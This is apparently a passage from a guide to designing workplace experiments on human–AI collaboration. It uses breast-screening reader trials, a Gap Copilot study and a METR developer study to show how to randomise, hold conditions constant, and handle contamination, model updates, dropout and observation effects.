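An English breast-screening trial shows how to isolate one difference during ordinary work. Laboratory experiments had long found that people detect fewer targets the longer they search. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms in batches of about 40, normally in the same order. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether the readers would find more cancers if one of them started at the other end of the batch, so that they would not both be tired when they reached the same woman's mammograms.

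The software that already managed the readers' work randomised each batch when a reader opened it. Over a year at each of 46 centres, it assigned 37,688 batches covering 1.19 million women. The 360 readers could see whether they were going forwards or backwards through a batch, so the researchers had both readers go backwards in half of the control batches. A reader going backwards therefore couldn't tell whether the colleague was too. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and 0.87% when they matched, a difference easily explained by chance.

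A later analysis suggests why. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found no drop in the share of cancers that readers detected as they worked through up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because of fewer false alarms. The drop in detection well known from laboratory studies therefore did not appear among professionals who set their own pace and chose their own breaks. Nobody randomised the length of the sessions, but recalls also fell over a session when batches were read in reverse, which helps to rule out the order of the women as the cause.

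An office could test the features discussed earlier in much the same way.

| Feature | Versions to compare | Randomise | Hold constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | Output appears mid-task, or waits for the clerk's next pause | Each clerk's days | Number and type of invoices |
| Batching | Invoices arrive singly, or in fours | Each clerk's weeks | Number and type of invoices |
| Number of agents | Two agents, or five | Each analyst's weeks | Outputs to review per hour |
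| Visibility | The manager sees each clerk's decisions, or only team totals | Teams | Targets and rewards |

The last column matters because changing one thing can also change another. An analyst with five agents usually has more output to review as well as more switching between agents. To isolate the effect of switching, the company would give the five agents longer jobs, so that together they produce as much per hour as the two agents.

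Randomising by day or week works only if the effect wears off quickly. A clerk who loses concentration after an interruption on Monday has probably recovered by Tuesday. But if weeks of interruptions teach the clerk to skip checks, the habit will carry over into the quiet days, and comparing interrupted days with quiet ones won't reveal it. The company should then keep each clerk in one condition for months. To test visibility, it should assign whole teams to one condition from the start, because a clerk who knows that the manager is watching the next desk is unlikely to feel unobserved.

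A company can test two features in one experiment by including every combination of them, which researchers call a factorial design.

| | Manager sees team totals | Manager sees each clerk's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices arrive singly | 50% | 62% |
| Invoices arrive in fours | 66% | 70% |

Batching raises detection by 16 points in the first column and 8 in the second, or 12 on average. Visibility raises it by 12 points in the first row and 4 in the second, or 8 on average. Every clerk contributes to both averages, so testing both changes takes little more data than testing one. The table also shows that batching helps less when the manager is watching, which separate experiments would not have revealed. However, estimating the difference between 16 and 8 as precisely as the average of 12 takes about four times as much data, so a small trial should aim to estimate the averages.

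If an experiment changes several things at once, the company can't tell which of them mattered. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. In the control group, pairs wrote a plan however they liked, and each person then had standard training and wrote a second document alone. In the treatment group, pairs had to talk the plan through on a call and have Copilot draft it from the transcript, and each person's training then presented AI as a "thought partner".

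The control group worked in the morning and the treatment group in the afternoon, so time of day could explain part of any difference. The treatment group also finished the first task with less favourable beliefs about AI than the control group, perhaps because the task had frustrated them. Their beliefs improved more during the second task, but Farach and colleagues think the improvement was probably a recovery and not an effect of the training. A factorial design would have randomised the drafting method and the training separately, with both versions of each in the morning and the afternoon. Asking about beliefs before the first task would have given a baseline.

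### The same staff and cases in both settings

The most direct way to test a laboratory finding is to have the same people judge the same cases in the laboratory and at work. Evans and colleagues did this with mammograms they added to a hospital's normal workload. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases the researchers would add. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on an added case, the system identified it as one the researchers had added.

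The comparison was inexact in two ways. The researchers could not control which radiologist read each added case, and only one radiologist read each of them in the clinic, so they had to treat the group of 14 as a single reader. They also could not change the setting without changing the share of cases with cancer. Radiologists in the clinic would have noticed at once if even 10% of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at the clinic's normal rate would have required thousands of healthy cases.

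Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, came closer to changing one feature at a time. For each of ten readers, they gathered up to 200 examinations that the reader had already judged at work. Five of the readers judged their own set twice more, once as a test in their usual reading room and once in a laboratory, at least four months apart and in varying order. The other five judged theirs again in a laboratory without the women's earlier mammograms. A further five readers judged one set twice under identical conditions, to show how much readers disagree with themselves.

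That last group's two readings scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so agreement between different settings shouldn't be expected to be much higher. Agreement between the tests and the original clinical decisions was 0.72 and 0.73 for readers who had the earlier images, and 0.69 for those who did not. The room seems to have made little difference. Not having the earlier images may have mattered more, but different people read without them, so the lower score could also reflect differences between the readers.

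Readers tended to score better on the tests than they had at work, and Soh and colleagues suggest that tests may inflate the share of cancers people find. Their choice of cases could produce the same result. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught at work and ten that the reader had missed, which fixes the reader's workplace score on these cases at 50%. A reader who has an 80% chance of catching any of these cancers on any occasion will score about 80% on the test without having changed at all. A company should therefore choose its cases before anyone has judged them, or at random from all those judged.

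The accounts office could add the features of real work in stages:

| Stage | Setting | Other work | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet room | None | None |
| 2 | Quiet room | A report to finish | None |
| 3 | Quiet room | A report to finish | As often as at the clerk's desk |
| 4 | Clerk's own desk | Ordinary work | Ordinary |

The drop in detection from stage 1 to stage 2 would show the effect of competing work, and the drop from stage 2 to stage 3 would show the effect of interruptions. Any difference that remains at stage 4 would come from things the quiet room cannot copy, such as a manager's opinion. All four stages need the same share of wrong invoices, or the prevalence effect will be mixed with the other effects. Clerks should not see the same invoice twice, so the company needs four sets of similar invoices and should randomise which set each clerk gets at each stage.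 It should also vary the order of the stages, because otherwise the effect of practice could be mistaken for an effect of the setting.

### Protecting the trial

**Staff influence one another.** A clerk who has the AI may tell a colleague without it which suppliers' invoices to distrust. The comparison group then gets some of the AI's benefit, which shrinks the measured difference. The main remedy is to randomise teams or sites that have little contact with each other. If that leaves too few teams, the company can randomise individual clerks and ask them each month what they have heard from colleagues, to at least learn whether the problem is large.

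**The supplier updates the model.** Wang and Baiocchi's design assumes that the algorithm stays the same, and they acknowledge that this is often untrue of large language models. The company should ask the supplier to fix the version for the length of the trial. If an update is unavoidable, every group with the AI should get it on the same day. Comparisons on any given date then remain fair, although long-time users will be used to the old version. The log should record which version produced each output. Some systems also adapt to each user by remembering earlier conversations. The company can turn that memory off, or leave it on and accept that the trial will measure how the person and the AI change together.

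**People drop out or withhold their work.** In the Gap experiment, 4.1% of control pairs failed to produce the joint plan, compared with 26.8% of pairs who had to follow the drafting method. Among pairs that produced a plan, those using the method scored 4.96 points lower out of 22 than control pairs. If the weakest pairs in the treatment group gave up, this comparison would make the method look better than it was.

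Farach and colleagues handled this in two ways. They analyzed every pair in its assigned group, whether or not it followed the instructions, because many pairs could not arrange the call. They also tested how much the missing plans could matter by removing 23.7% of the control group's plans, which matched the treatment group's completion rate. Removing the lowest-scoring plans gave a difference of −7.01 points, and removing the highest-scoring plans gave −3.34. The method therefore looks worse in both cases, provided that it never led a pair to finish a plan they would otherwise have abandoned. Failure to produce a plan was also a drawback of the method, which they reported separately.

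METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a harder problem because some tasks never entered its trial. It paid 57 software developers to submit tasks, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Recorded times were also unreliable for developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR concluded that its results gave only very weak evidence of how much AI sped developers up.

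Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop them from choosing tasks by condition, but METR expects that more of them would then refuse to take part. It suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and better pay. An office's software can instead enter every invoice into the trial without anyone having to submit it. Staff also have less reason to avoid a trial of batching or interruptions, because everyone keeps the AI.

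**People know that researchers are studying them.** If clerks in both groups become more careful, the measured detection rate will be too high, but the difference between the groups may be unaffected. That difference will shrink if everyone becomes so careful that little room for improvement remains. Where the law and its agreements with staff allow it, the company should collect the same data for some weeks before announcing the trial and check whether behaviour changes on the day of the announcement. It can also leave the first few weeks of the trial out of the analysis. Staff can know that a trial is under way without knowing what it compares, as the English mammogram readers knew their reading order but not their group.

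### When to observe or interview instead

An office with six clerks is too small for a stepped double wedge. Even a three-month version needs six schedules, with one clerk on each, so nobody could tell an effect of the AI from a difference between clerks. The clerks can still switch between single invoices and batches in randomly chosen weeks. Their manager would learn more about the effects of long use from interviews and a careful log than from a trial too small to detect them.

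Observation should also come first when nobody knows what staff do with the AI. Redesigning the page that explains the AI's reading is pointless if no clerk opens it. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026), three teams of four researchers tried to produce a paper with AI tools in 100 minutes. A silent observer sat with each team and noted whether the team accepted, changed or rejected what the AI produced. For 27 of the 33 recorded exchanges, the observers had no decision to note.

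Sankaran and Banerjee point out that people may have judged the 27 outputs privately, or that the observers may have been overloaded, so the figure does not show that the teams accepted them unread. The session also could not separate the effect of AI from that of a tight deadline. It did produce a testable hypothesis that teams under time pressure evaluate fewer outputs together when each member uses a private assistant than when they share one. It also showed that a future study would need a better way to record decisions than an observer taking notes by hand.

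Interviews are most useful after a trial has found an unexplained effect. If the benefit of the AI fades, the log can show whether clerks are accepting more of its errors or rejecting more of its correct readings, but not why, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews. Clerks might accept more errors because they trust the system, because a new target leaves them no time, or because a supervisor told them to stop querying small amounts. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and only the first concerns what clerks think of the AI.

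An experiment can be unethical or come too late. A hospital should not withdraw a tool that it knows prevents deaths to measure skill loss, though it can study what happens during a planned outage. A company that has already given everyone the AI can no longer measure the global effect on its existing staff, because all of them have used it. A company that is about to introduce the AI office by office can draw the order of the offices at random, which gives it the starting half of the double wedge for little more work than keeping good records.
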